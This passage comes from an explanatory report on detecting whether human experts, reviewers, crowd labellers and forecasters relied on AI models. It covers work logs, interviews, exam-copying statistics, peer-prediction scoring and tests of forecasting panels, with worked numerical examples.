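Planted markers require a document that an expert might give to a model and an answer long enough to contain the planted phrase. Work records do not have these limits, but they lack the control over error rates that the organiser's random choice gives markers. An overseer has to interpret the records, and there is usually an innocent explanation for what they show.

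A saved prompt is the most informative record because it can show what the expert asked the model to decide. In the Texas explosion case, a prompt showed that the expert had chosen the conclusion in advance, which no analysis of the finished report's style could have revealed. But an expert who volunteers prompts may leave some out, so even a record that looks complete doesn't prove the expert asked nothing else.

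Some organisers require such records from the start. UNIST, a South Korean university, announced a government research contest in which entrants use commercial AI and submit a report on that use, with links, logs and a checklist. Because the rules allow AI, contestants have little reason to hide their use of it, while an expert who has promised not to use a model has much more reason to withhold a log.

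A draft history shows how a document grew. If a reviewer's notes on a flawed experiment appear on Monday and a polished version on Thursday, the reviewer has good evidence that the criticism came before the polishing. This is why NeurIPS asked authors who appealed against a rejection for a version history. A finished review that appears in one block is harder to interpret, because the reviewer may have copied it from a chatbot, written it in another program or dictated it.

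Typing and pasting logs have the same ambiguity, and experiments with online workers show only roughly how much they catch. If the classifier in the experiment by Veselovsky and colleagues was right about how many unrestricted workers used a model, direct signs such as pasted leftovers identified at most about two in five of those who did. Xu and Malkin could not measure how often their pasting criteria were wrong, because nobody knew which respondents had used a model. Counting how often someone pastes would also flag a careful person who drafted every answer elsewhere.

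Timing can rule out careful work. At 250 words a minute, a 9,000-word paper takes 36 minutes to read. If a reviewer submits a detailed report ten minutes after first opening the file, the editor has reason to ask how they produced it. The reviewer may have used a model, skimmed the paper, or already known it from an earlier public version. A long interval is even less informative, because a file can stay open unread.

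### Questioning the expert

An overseer can also ask the expert to explain the judgment. If a reviewer wrote that an experiment lacks a proper control, the overseer could ask which control is missing and what result would have changed the reviewer's mind. A reviewer who copied the criticism without understanding it may struggle to answer. A live conversation is a better test than email, because an expert can ask a model to draft an email reply.

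Honest experts can fail an interview about their judgments because they forget details, especially if they reviewed several papers two months earlier, or because they explain themselves badly under pressure. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30% of experts who took their judgment from a model fail the interview, compared with 10% of those who worked alone. If 20% of all experts relied on a model, failing the interview raises the probability that an expert did so to only 43%, and passing lowers it to about 16%.

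Even a perfect interview would test whether an expert understands an idea, not where the idea came from. An expert who took a criticism from a model and checked it thoroughly could defend it as well as one who thought of it alone. Evidence of understanding may be all the institution needs for a single opinion, but it does not show that a panel's members reached their views separately.

### The cost to privacy

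Logs detailed enough to show how an expert reached a judgment also record much that the institution doesn't need to know. A full typing log shows when the expert worked and what they deleted, which might include a harsh first reaction to a colleague's work. A consultant's prompts may contain another client's confidential material. Experts who dictate because of a disability might have to disclose it to explain why their text appeared in blocks.

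An institution can make records of the work less intrusive by logging only the times and lengths of changes, or by letting experts keep their own drafts and show the relevant part if a question arises. It has to announce the arrangement before the work begins, because an expert who saved no drafts cannot produce them later. Fuller surveillance would intrude on every honest expert and still miss a model consulted on a phone.

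## Can shared errors reveal a shared model?

Scores, labels and multiple-choice answers have no writing style, and a single one reveals almost nothing about how an expert reached it. But if experts have answered many of the same questions, an overseer can check whether they make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes can show that a panel is less independent than it appears. They seldom prove that a particular member used a model, because experts who have never used one also share mistakes.

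### Lessons from exam copying

Exam boards have long used shared mistakes to look for students who copied. Identical wrong answers are the most informative, because most questions have several possible wrong answers.

Suppose two experts both miss the same 20 four-option questions and choose the same wrong option on 16 of them. The simplest measure, which Harpp and Hogan (1993) proposed, divides the number of identical wrong answers by the number of questions both people missed. Here it is 16/20, or 0.80. This ratio does not account for how often two people would match by chance.

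Bellezza and Bellezza (1989) calculated that chance in a method called error similarity analysis. If two people who both miss a question choose the same wrong option with probability $p$, independently from one question to the next, the probability of at least $k$ matches in $N$ shared errors is

$$\sum_{x=k}^{N}\binom{N}{x}p^x(1-p)^{N-x}$$

If the three wrong options are equally tempting, $p$ is 3 × (1/3)², or one third. The two experts would then match on about 6.7 of the 20 questions on average, and 16 matches would be extremely unlikely. But wrong options are rarely equally tempting. If one attracts 60% of mistaken experts and the others 20% each, $p$ rises to 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2², or 0.44.

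| Share of mistaken experts who choose each wrong option | Expected matches in 20 shared errors | Chance of 16 or more matches |
|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 6.7 | 1 in 40,000 |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 8.8 | 1 in 880 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 13.2 | 1 in 7 |

The two experts gave the same answers in every row. The rows differ only in the assumed rate at which unaided experts who both miss a question choose the same wrong option. Changing that assumption reduces the evidence against the two experts from overwhelming to negligible, so an overseer has to measure the actual rate.

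Comparing more pairs also makes it more likely that some will match closely by chance. A pool of 100 experts contains 4,950 pairs. If every pair were innocent, had missed 20 questions in common, and had a 1 in 880 chance of at least 16 matches, we would expect between five and six pairs to match that closely.

### Better indices, and what they assume

Error similarity analysis has other weaknesses. *Posts on psychometrics* quotes a 1993 review in which the statistician Robert Frary objected that the method ignores identical right answers, each person's overall performance and how appealing each wrong option is. Other indices deal with some of these problems.

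| Index | What it counts | Main assumption about people who did not copy |
|---|---|---|
| K-index | Identical wrong answers | People with similar numbers of errors match the suspected source at similar rates |
| S2 | Identical wrong answers, plus right answers weighted by how likely they are to have been copied | As above, with a different probability distribution |
| γ | All identical answers | Weak and strong candidates who miss a question are drawn to the same wrong options |
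| ω | All identical answers | The appeal of each option changes with ability in a way that a statistical model can estimate |

The Educational Testing Service, which administers the SAT, has used the K-index. Holland (1996), in *Assessing Unusual Agreement Between the Incorrect Answers of Two Examinees*, found that the index usually overstates the probability of a coincidence, which favours the candidate.

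The ω index shows how to include right answers. Suppose an expert would match the suspected source on question $i$ with probability $\pi_i$ without copying. If the two give the same answer to $M$ questions, the standardised index is

$$\frac{M-\sum_i \pi_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i \pi_i(1-\pi_i)}}$$

Suppose a test has 30 easy questions, where the expert has a 90% chance of matching the source, and 10 hard ones, where the chance is 30%. The expected number of matches is 27 + 3, or 30, and the denominator, which is the standard deviation, is about 2.2. An expert who matches on 37 questions is therefore 3.2 standard deviations above expectation. Each extra match adds one to the numerator whether the question is easy or hard, but the hard questions leave room for seven matches above expectation and the easy ones for only three.

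The result is only as accurate as the estimates of $\pi_i$. Romero, Riascos and Jara (2014), in *A derivation of the optimal answer-copying index and some applications*, tested several versions of the γ and ω indices on 12 national school exams in Colombia. For each exam, they picked 100,000 pairs of pupils who had sat in different rooms and so could not have copied from each other. They set every index to flag 1 innocent pair in 1,000. One version of γ flagged between 1.7 and 2.6 pairs per 1,000, depending on the exam, while the best version of ω flagged between 0.5 and 1.1.

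Pupils in different rooms make a good comparison group because they could not see each other's papers. Physical distance doesn't rule out a shared source for experts, because two experts on different continents can consult the same chatbot. As with reference answers, the overseer therefore needs a comparison group that worked before 2023 or under supervision.

A more accurate model also leaves fewer mistakes to compare. In *The Power of the K-Index (or PMIR) to Detect Copying*, Lewis and Thayer (1998) raise the case of someone who copies from a source with no wrong answers, so there are no shared errors for an index to count. If a model gets 95 of 100 questions right, two experts who copy all its answers will share only five mistakes. With wrong options as tempting as in the middle row of the first table, two unaided experts who both missed those five questions would give the same five wrong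 answers 1.6% of the time.

Thompson, in *Holland K Index and K Variants for Forensics*, prefers S2 because many answers copied from a stronger student will be right. But when an expert gives a right answer, the answer alone doesn't show whether the expert copied it or knew it.

### Unusual patterns in one person's answers

An overseer can also look for experts who answer hard questions correctly but get easy ones wrong. This is unusual for a human, but questions that are easy for people may be hard for a model, for example because they include a diagram.

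One measure, called $G$, counts the pairs of questions in which someone got the easier one wrong and the harder one right. Suppose five questions run from easiest to hardest. An expert who misses only the third and fifth has a $G$ of 1, because the only such pair is the third and fourth questions. An expert with the same total score who misses the first two and gets the last three right has a $G$ of 6.

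In *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses*, Strugatski and Alexandron (2024) had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each answer two tests 20 times, a 22-question chemistry test for school pupils and a 20-question section of a university entrance exam. When chatbots supplied 5% of the answer sheets, their answer patterns were clearly more irregular than the humans' on $G$ and three related measures. At 25%, most of the differences were no longer statistically significant.

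This is partly because the measures define what is normal using the whole pool, including the chatbots' answers. The samples also shrank, from 380 human answer sheets to 60, which makes any difference harder to establish. Either way, looking for outliers works poorly on a panel in which a quarter of the members use a model. Strugatski and Alexandron also warn that learning disabilities can produce irregular patterns. A specialist who knows one difficult topic well but has forgotten the basics of another could presumably produce them too.

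In earlier work reported by Inside Higher Ed, researchers could identify ChatGPT's answers to multiple-choice chemistry exams with nearly 100% accuracy, but they had tested only the old GPT-3.5. Attempts to detect cheating by real people have had more modest results. For *The Detection of Cheating on E-Exams in Higher Education*, Ranger, Schmidt and Wolgast (2020) ran a mock psychology exam in which they induced some students to collude or gave them answers in advance. A classifier that combined 18 indicators, including identical wrong answers, caught 42% of the cheaters and wrongly flagged about 1% of the others. The most useful indicator was how often students changed their answers, which an overseer can see only with a record of the work.

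### Removing the agreement that a model explains

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method designed for cases where people may be copying a model's answers. The method does not require known correct answers, so it suits labels such as whether a comment is offensive.

The method extends peer prediction, which scores people by how well their answers correspond to those of their peers. Ordinary peer prediction can reward people who all copy the same model, because their answers correspond closely. Zhang and colleagues compare workers only on questions to which the model gave the same answer:

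1. The overseer has a model answer the questions and groups them by its answer, $k$.
2. For each question $q$ that worker $i$ answered, the overseer randomly picks a peer $j$ who also answered it. The worker gains a point if the two answers agree.
3. The overseer picks another question $q'$ from the same group that the peer answered. The worker loses a point if their answer to $q$ agrees with the peer's answer to $q'$.
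4. The overseer averages the points within each group and combines the groups in proportion to how often the model gave each answer.

The worker's score is therefore

$$S_i=\sum_k P(Z=k)\,\frac{1}{|M_{ik}|}\sum_{q\in M_{ik}}\left[T(x_{iq},x_{jq},k)-T(x_{iq},x_{jq'},k)\right]$$

Here $Z$ is the model's answer, $M_{ik}$ is the set of questions in group $k$ that worker $i$ answered, and $x_{iq}$ is the worker's answer to question $q$. $T$ is 1 if two answers agree and 0 if they do not. For yes-or-no questions, agreeing normally means giving the same answer. With more options, the overseer counts answers $h$ and $l$ as agreeing if they occur together on the same question more often than their separate frequencies would predict:

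$$P(h,l\mid k)>P(h\mid k)\,P(l\mid k)$$

Suppose a model labels 100 comments toxic. The overseer scores two workers by how often they agree on the same comment, minus how often one worker's label for a comment matches the other's label for a different comment. Workers who copy the model always match in both comparisons, so each scores 1 − 1, or 0. Now suppose two careful workers each call 70 of the comments toxic. They both say toxic for 60 comments and not toxic for 20, so they agree on 80%. Their labels for different comments match 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, of the time, so each scores 0.80 − 0.58, or 0.22.

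A worker who copies the model calls all 100 comments toxic. Those labels match a careful peer's 70% of the time, whether the peer labelled the same comment or a different one. Because the two rates are equal, the copier scores 0. Two copiers match each other 100% of the time in both comparisons, so they also score 0. A simple count of agreement would rank the copiers above the careful workers.

### When honest work scores highest

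The copiers score exactly 0 in this example because they and the overseer got identical answers from the model. In practice, answers vary between runs, so a copier can score above 0. Suppose the copier's run calls only 90 of the 100 comments toxic, and a careful peer agrees with three quarters of the copier's labels in both the toxic and the non-toxic group. The copier then agrees with the peer 75% of the time when their labels are for the same comment and 66% when they are for different comments. This gives the copier a score of 0.09, still well below 0.22.

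Zhang and colleagues set out two kinds of condition for the method to work. They let $X_i$ be the answer worker $i$ would reach through honest effort and $Z_i$ the answer the worker could get from a model. The relation between two answers $A$ and $B$ that remains once the overseer knows the model's answer $Z$ is

$$I(A;B\mid Z)=\sum_z P(z)\sum_{a,b}\left|P(a,b\mid z)-P(a\mid z)P(b\mid z)\right|$$

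The expected score rises with this quantity. For workers who answer some questions honestly and copy or guess the rest, honest effort scores highest if

$$I(X_i;X_j\mid Z)>\max\left\{I(Z_i;Z_j\mid Z),\;I(Z_i;X_j\mid Z)\right\}$$

Beyond what the overseer's model explains, two honest workers must have more in common than any pair that includes a copier.

Ruling out every way of using a model requires stronger conditions. Once the overseer has an answer from their own run of the model, a worker's model answer must add almost no information about the truth. Two workers' model answers must also be almost unrelated once the truth and the overseer's answer are known. Under these conditions, no strategy can beat honest effort by more than a small margin.

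The researchers tested both conditions on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three small open-weight models, and the stronger conditions did not hold. Even when one model produced all the answers, answers from separate runs were still related after the researchers accounted for a further run.

The weaker condition usually held when the overseer used the same model as the copier. In the comparison of honest pairs with pairs of model answers, it failed in one of 100 combinations of models and labels, where GPT-4 supplied all the answers for the task of choosing the better of two responses. When the overseer used a different model, more of the copier's agreement with human workers often remained, so guessing the wrong model makes the method less reliable.

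### How well the method found copiers

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two sets of human labels. In the first, Mechanical Turk workers judged whether 3,459 social media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic. Five workers labelled each comment, and each worker labelled 73 on average. In the second, people recruited through Prolific compared pairs of model-written responses on a five-point scale. Two ordinary labellers and two experts judged each of 10,461 pairs, and each person judged about 180.

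Nobody knew which of these workers had used a model, so the researchers treated them all as honest and replaced some with simulated cheaters. One type of cheater copied a model on every question. Another chose labels at random in proportion to how common each label was, and a third gave the most common label 90% of the time and guessed otherwise. Each type made up between 0% and 20% of the workers.

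The table gives the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen honest worker scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater. An AUC of 1 means the score separates them perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance. The copiers and the overseer used separate runs of GPT-4. The simpler methods include counting agreement, ordinary peer prediction and expectation-maximisation, which estimates the true labels and each worker's reliability together.

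| Labels | Best simpler method, average AUC | Zhang and colleagues' method, average AUC | Best simpler method, bottom-tenth AUC | Zhang and colleagues' method, bottom-tenth AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Offensive | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Toxic | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Preferred response | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.77 |

The bottom-tenth columns give the AUC that a method fell below in only a tenth of the trials. On preference labels, the simpler methods sometimes did worse than chance because the copiers agreed with each other so much that they looked like the reliable workers. On the other labels, the new method's average advantage was small. When copiers used GPT-3.5 on the preference labels, expectation-maximisation did better than the new method, reaching 0.96 compared with 0.91.

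An AUC of 0.85 is useful for judging a dataset but not for accusing individual workers. When a cheater is compared with an honest worker, the cheater scores higher 15% of the time. Some of the original workers also scored below the average cheater, though a few of them may really have been cheating. Even Binoculars, which ranks reviews more accurately, misses most GPT-4o reviews when set to its strictest threshold.

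The method usually still beat ordinary peer prediction when the overseer had the model's answers to only half the questions, and in the easiest cases a fifth was enough. If the overseer doesn't know which model the workers used, they can calculate a score with each likely model and keep the lowest, because an honest worker should score well with all of them and a copier should score badly with at least one. This worked in a test where copiers chose between two models that the overseer also had.

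The researchers also tried a version for peer reviews. GPT-4 scored each review on 19 aspects, such as novelty and clarity, giving 1 if the review was positive about the aspect, −1 if it was negative and 0 if it didn't mention it. The researchers then treated each review's scores as a vector, removed the component along the vector for a model's review, and compared what remained.

Suppose the lists cover only clarity, novelty and experiments, and the model's review is (1, 0, −1). One reviewer's list is (1, −1, −1). Subtracting its projection onto the model's review leaves (0, −1, 0), a complaint about novelty. A second reviewer's list is (1, −1, 0), which leaves (0.5, −1, 0.5). These remainders have a cosine similarity of 0.82, so the two reviewers get credit for an objection that the model did not make, whereas a review copied from the model would have a remainder of zero.

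In simulations with 500 papers from ICLR 2024, this worked better than comparing the full lists. Zhang and colleagues regard it as a preliminary step, because the mathematical guarantees do not apply and human reviews are noisy.

### Experts who blend their view with a model's

The failure of the stronger conditions matters most for experts who use a model to adjust their own judgment. In the example with 100 comments, suppose a careful worker is unsure about 10 of the 30 comments they labelled not toxic, asks the model, and changes all 10 to toxic. If their peer had labelled seven of those 10 toxic, the two now agree on 84% of the comments, and they would agree on 62% if the overseer compared their labels on different comments. The worker's score is still 0.22, so the method does not detect the model's influence.

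Zhang and colleagues consider mixing one's own answer with the model's complex and impractical for online workers, who cheat mainly to save effort. Among experts, though, such mixing is probably the most common kind of influence. The physicians who consulted CORA, for example, started from their own answers. *Students' Use of Generative AI Tools in Multiple Choice Exams* also suggests that people's own knowledge affects what they gain from a model. In a graduate statistics course, access to AI was associated with better exam scores only among students who had prepared adequately.

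Another problem arises when the model is more accurate than the experts. Suppose the model is always right and the experts' mistakes are independent. All questions in a group then have the same right answer, so one expert's answer to a question doesn't help predict another's. Honest, independent experts would score 0, just like copiers, while two experts who shared a misconception could score higher. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend the method for subjective questions and for tasks where human experts set the standard. As models improve, human experts set the standard for fewer factual questions.

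### Innocent reasons for the same mistake

Some questions mislead many people independently, as the geometry did in Knight and Leveson's software experiment. If an overseer pools easy and hard questions, even experts with nothing in common will seem to make correlated errors, because most of them will get the hard questions wrong and the easy ones right. Comparing which wrong answers two experts chose on questions they both missed reduces this problem but does not remove it, since a misleading question often has one especially attractive wrong answer.

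Experts also learn from the same teachers, textbooks and papers. Romero and colleagues warn that people with similar educational backgrounds are likely to give similar answers. Suppose two experts who both get a question wrong choose the same wrong option 44% of the time in general, but 60% of the time if they trained at the same hospital. About 5% of pairs who trained together would then match on at least 16 of 20 shared errors, compared with about 1 in 880 pairs in general. The overseer therefore needs to use unaided experts with a similar background as the comparison group.

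Models learn from human writing, including its mistakes. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) compared the probability that models assigned to each wrong option with the share of students who chose it, and found moderate correlations. Small models resembled the students about as much as large ones did. An expert can therefore make the same mistake as a model when both have learned a common misconception.

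This weakens a direct comparison between an expert and a model. Suppose the model always chooses the wrong option that 60% of mistaken experts choose. An unaided expert who misses the same 20 questions will match the model on 12 of them on average, and on 16 or more about 5% of the time. An overseer who assumed that all wrong options were equally likely would again put the chance of 16 or more matches at 1 in 40,000.

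Shared misconceptions also violate the assumption in Zhang and colleagues' method that honest answers and model answers are related only through the truth. If a model has learned a bias that most experts share, honest experts lose credit for agreement that the bias explains, and they may score little better than those who copy the model's answers.

### Evidence about a panel and evidence about a member

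Small similarities between many pairs can show that a panel is not independent even when no single pair stands out. Suppose all ten members miss the same 20 questions, and unaided experts who miss one of these questions choose the same wrong option 44% of the time. If the average pair matches on 11 of the 20, that is too few matches to show that a particular pair is not independent, because unaided pairs match on at least 11 questions 22% of the time.

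Across the panel's 45 pairs, however, 900 comparisons would produce 495 matches, compared with 396 expected. That excess is about 3.6 standard deviations if one wrong option attracts 60% of mistaken experts and the others 20% each. Treating the comparisons as independent would give 6.6, which is far too high because each expert belongs to nine pairs. The panel's errors are clearly more alike than those of the comparison group.

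The shared errors could still come from a model, a popular textbook or a faulty dataset that everyone used. The cause hardly matters to an organiser who only wants to know how much to trust the panel's average, because correlated errors make the average less reliable in every case.

The overseer can test whether a model caused the excess matches by checking whether they occur mainly where that model makes the same mistake. This pattern is stronger evidence if unaided experts rarely choose the model's wrong option. Even then, the pattern may not identify the model, because different models share many of their errors.

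Another test is to compare supervised and unsupervised answers. In Colombia, Romero and colleagues found that their index generally flagged fewer pairs in schools where government staff supervised the exam. It also flagged far fewer in October, when only a third of pupils took a given subject at the same time, than in May, when all of them did. The researchers caution that the groups may have differed in other ways. An institution could avoid that problem by having the same experts answer similar sets of questions with and without supervision, in random order. A shared textbook could not explain excess matches that disappeared under supervision.

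Accusing one member requires much more evidence. A match between two experts does not show whether both used a model, or whether one did and the other made the same mistake unaided. Comparing each expert's answers with the model's avoids this ambiguity but takes many questions. Under ideal conditions, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) correctly identified 13 of 14 different models by matching their answers to 500 specially chosen questions against stored responses. Those models answered every question themselves, whereas an expert may consult a model on only a handful of cases and reject some of its answers. An overseer may also have almost nothing to compare, as when a peer reviewer scores only five papers.

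Colombia's exam authority uses these indices to order retakes for whole rooms, not to accuse individual pupils. If an index flags more than 60% of the pupils in a room, everyone in the room has to retake the exam under stricter supervision. This lets the authority act on strong evidence of widespread copying without deciding who copied, but pupils who worked alone have to retake the exam too.

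## Can forecasting panels and red teams be checked?

Forecasts are easier than most expert judgments to check for a shared model's influence, because they are dated numbers and everyone eventually learns the right answer. Even so, the most direct study so far could not settle whether human forecasters had followed language models. Red teams are harder to check, because nobody knows how many faults there were to find.

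### Did human forecasts follow the models?

On Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, people estimate the probability that an event will happen by a certain date, and the site combines their estimates into a community forecast. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro answer 568 yes-or-no questions in 2025, all of which had resolved between 2019 and 2025. The error of a forecast is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 70% forecast for an event that happened has an error of −0.3.

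The three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, with individual pairs ranging from 0.74 to 0.82. All three overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points. On 154 questions, all three were right and nearly certain, which suggests that they had seen the outcome in training, but leaving these questions out only changed the average correlation to 0.78. Spiro concludes that the three models amount to one oracle with some noise. Together they are equivalent to about 1.2 independent models. Spiro gives 1.3, but that is the upper limit for any number of such models.

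Part of that correlation is luck. If two people independently give a coin a 50% chance of heads and it lands heads, both are wrong by 50 points in the same direction. The community forecast gives a rough upper limit on how much luck matters. Its average squared error (Brier score) was 0.084, while the variance of the models' errors was about 0.16. Unpredictable outcomes can account for at most 0.084 of that variance, so alone they would produce a correlation of at most about 0.5. The models must also share some other source of error, but this may include ignorance of recent news, because they saw only each question's title and background.

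Spiro then looked for signs that people had absorbed the models' errors after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. For 179 questions that were open both before and after the release, Spiro compared the last community forecast before November 2022 with the first one after 1 February 2023. The forecasts had tended to move towards the models' answers (a correlation of 0.20, p = 0.007). But people and models could both have been moving towards the truth, so Spiro separated the two with a regression:

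$$\Delta = \beta_0 + \beta_1 R + \beta_2 D + \varepsilon$$

Here $\Delta$ is the change in the community forecast, $R$ is the distance from the earlier forecast to the outcome, $D$ is the distance from the earlier forecast to the models' answer, and $\varepsilon$ is what the other terms leave unexplained. Spiro estimated $\beta_0$ at −0.015, the coefficient on $R$ at 0.061 and the coefficient on $D$ at 0.023.

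Suppose the community gave an event a 40% chance, the models gave it 60%, and it happened. Then $R$ is 0.6 and $D$ is 0.2. The regression predicts that the community forecast rose by about 2.6 points, with 3.7 points attributed to the truth and 0.5 to the models, less the constant 1.5. The models' estimated effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.36), meaning that an estimate at least this far from zero would occur about a third of the time even if the models had no influence.

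The study was too small to rule out influence. If the true pull were 0.023, a study of this size would detect it only 23% of the time. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would detect it reliably, but the paper's own standard error implies about 1,300. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.027 to 0.073, so the community might have given the models as much as 7% of the weight. That would do no harm in a panel of ten, but in a crowd of a hundred independent forecasters, each as accurate as the model, any weight above 2% makes the average worse.

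The timing is a bigger limitation. The later forecasts were made as little as two months after ChatGPT's release, when none of the three models existed. The study therefore uses the newer models' answers as a stand-in to test whether an early, much weaker ChatGPT had already influenced skilled forecasters, and it cannot show what forecasters do now.

Spiro also compared human and model biases by topic. On technology questions that resolved before ChatGPT's release, both the community and the models overestimated the chance of a yes by 25 points on average. Across five topics, the human and model biases correlated at 0.87 before the release and −0.28 after it. Spiro attributes the early resemblance to the models learning human biases from their training data. Luck may also have contributed. If fewer technologies arrived on time than anyone could have foreseen, people and models would look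 equally overoptimistic.

The later fall is weak evidence that people corrected their biases, because it was not statistically significant and rests on 60 questions, including eight on technology and six on health. The early resemblance matters more to an overseer because it is further evidence that sharing a model's mistakes does not prove that someone used the model.

### Models that forecast about as well as experts

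The forecasters in Spiro's study had little to gain from copying a model, since the best of the three had a Brier score of 0.161, nearly twice the community's 0.084 (lower is better). Forecasters have much more reason to copy current models. Metaculus runs tournaments that compare ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. The bot team trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. In the summer 2026 tournament, the gap was only 0.26 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935; Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

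The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compared AI systems, which keep improving, with human forecasts collected in 2024. The institute acknowledges that its comparison depends on an extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. De Neufville (2026), who works with a company that makes one of the AI agents in the Metaculus Cup, a live forecasting contest, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that such agents held five of the top ten places in August 2026.

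The Metaculus competition rules, last changed in June 2025, also let forecasters use AI tools as long as their final forecasts reflect their own decisions and understanding. The general rules do not require forecasters to disclose this use, though individual competitions can add their own rules. Under the general rules, a forecaster can therefore ask a model for a probability, find its reasoning convincing and submit the same number without telling anyone.

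### What is lost when forecasts converge

As in the earlier example of ten judges, more accurate members need not make a better panel, and a formula shows why. For forecasts $p_1,\dots,p_n$ with average $\bar p$ and an outcome $y$ of 0 or 1, the error of the average is

$$(\bar p-y)^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i(p_i-y)^2-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i(p_i-\bar p)^2$$

The squared error of a panel's average forecast equals its members' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. Suppose two forecasters give an event 60% and 80%, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. The variance is 0.01, so the panel's squared error is 0.09. If both consult a model and say 70%, their average squared error falls to 0.09, but the variance falls to zero, so the panel's squared error is still 0.09.

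In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues at Mantic, an AI forecasting company, used this relation to explain which models work best together. They tested five models on 113 Metaculus questions: GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a model they had trained for forecasting. They tried all 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among these models with at most three from any one model. The best combination used two forecasts from their own model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok.

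Grok was only the third most accurate model by itself, but excluding it lowered the team's score the most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Excluding either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar. The researchers did not calculate margins of error, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact figures. The result suggests that a human panel may gain more from a member who consults an unusual model, or none, than from another who consults a popular one.

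Discussion does not make up for a panel's lack of diversity. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, had groups of three models forecast 202 questions, read one another's reasoning and then revise their forecasts. Error fell by about 4% when the three models were different and had the same information, but three copies of the same model did not improve. The evidence for the 4% improvement is modest, because the researchers tested four arrangements and the p-value of 0.017 would not remain significant after a strict correction for multiple tests.

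The problem is worse for numerical estimates. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) had 15 fairly small open-weight models estimate 529 quantities that people can usually only guess. They asked each model every question about 350 times and measured errors in powers of ten. For a typical model, about 91% of the variation in error was common to all its answers to the same question. Thirty answers were therefore equivalent to only 1.1 independent ones, and averaging them reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. If the errors on each question had been centred on zero, averaging would have reduced the error by 74% to 79%.

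Using different models helped a little. Teams of five models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams of copies of a single model, but no mixture beat the most accurate model. All the models overestimated quantities below about two million and underestimated larger ones. If ten advisers each ask such a model how many households a flood would affect, the average of their answers will contain nearly all of the model's error. Letting the advisers discuss the number may only hide that error. After three rounds of debate, the models' answers were 93% less spread out, but the error they shared had not changed.

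### A test for a forecasting panel

An organiser can measure a model's influence more directly than Spiro could by recording the model's forecasts at the same time as the panel's:

1. Recruit a comparison group to forecast the same questions under supervision and without models. Divide it at random into two halves.
2. When the panel members submit their forecasts, run one or more current models on each question with the same public news, and save the answers where no panel member can see them.
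3. For each question, note the member's forecast $p$, the model's forecast $m$, and the average forecasts of the two halves, $c_1$ and $c_2$, all made at about the same time.
4. Estimate the weight that the member gives to the model:

$$w=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(p-c_1,\;m-c_2)}{\mathrm{Cov}(m-c_1,\;m-c_2)}$$

The covariance, Cov, measures how much two quantities rise and fall together from one question to the next. If the comparison group gives an event 40%, the model 60% and the member 50%, the member's forecast is halfway between the group's and the model's. One such forecast doesn't prove that the member used the model, because the member may have had other reasons for it, but a member whose forecasts are usually about halfway will have a $w$ of about 0.5.

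Using two halves prevents a false alarm. If the organiser compared both the member and the model with the same average, and that average happened to be 10 points too low on some question, both would seem 10 points too high. Over many questions, such errors would look like influence. The test also avoids the problem of luck in Spiro's correlations, because it compares forecasts with one another rather than with outcomes. Biases common to all human forecasters also cancel out, provided the comparison group shares them. This test measures the agreement that a model explains, whereas the conditioned agreement method for labels discards it.

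Detecting model use takes far fewer questions for a panel than for an individual. Suppose a member's own reasons typically move their forecast 10 points from the comparison group's, while the model's forecast is typically 15 points from it. With a large comparison group, the standard error of the weight $w$ after $N$ questions is roughly $10/(15\sqrt{N})$. For one member, that is 0.15 after 20 questions, which is too imprecise to detect a weight of 0.2, and 0.07 after 100. If the organiser averages the forecasts of ten members whose own reasons are independent, the standard error after 20 questions is about 0.05, which is small enough to detect a weight of 0.2 clearly.

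A high $w$ can still have an innocent cause, such as a news report that the members and the model found but the comparison group missed. If the model's forecasts proved no more accurate than the comparison group's, better information probably does not explain why the members departed from the group in the same direction as the model.

Human forecasts can also influence the model. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model with web search can find human forecasts of the same question and copy them. The organiser should therefore give the model news but no market prices or crowd forecasts. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots for this reason in its spring 2026 tournament.

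Running the model later would defeat the purpose, because its training data might by then include the outcome. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) tested 15 models on questions from the prediction platform Manifold Markets. The leading commercial models' advantage over small ones shrank from 35.8% to 8.9% when Douven counted only questions that resolved after every model's training data ended.

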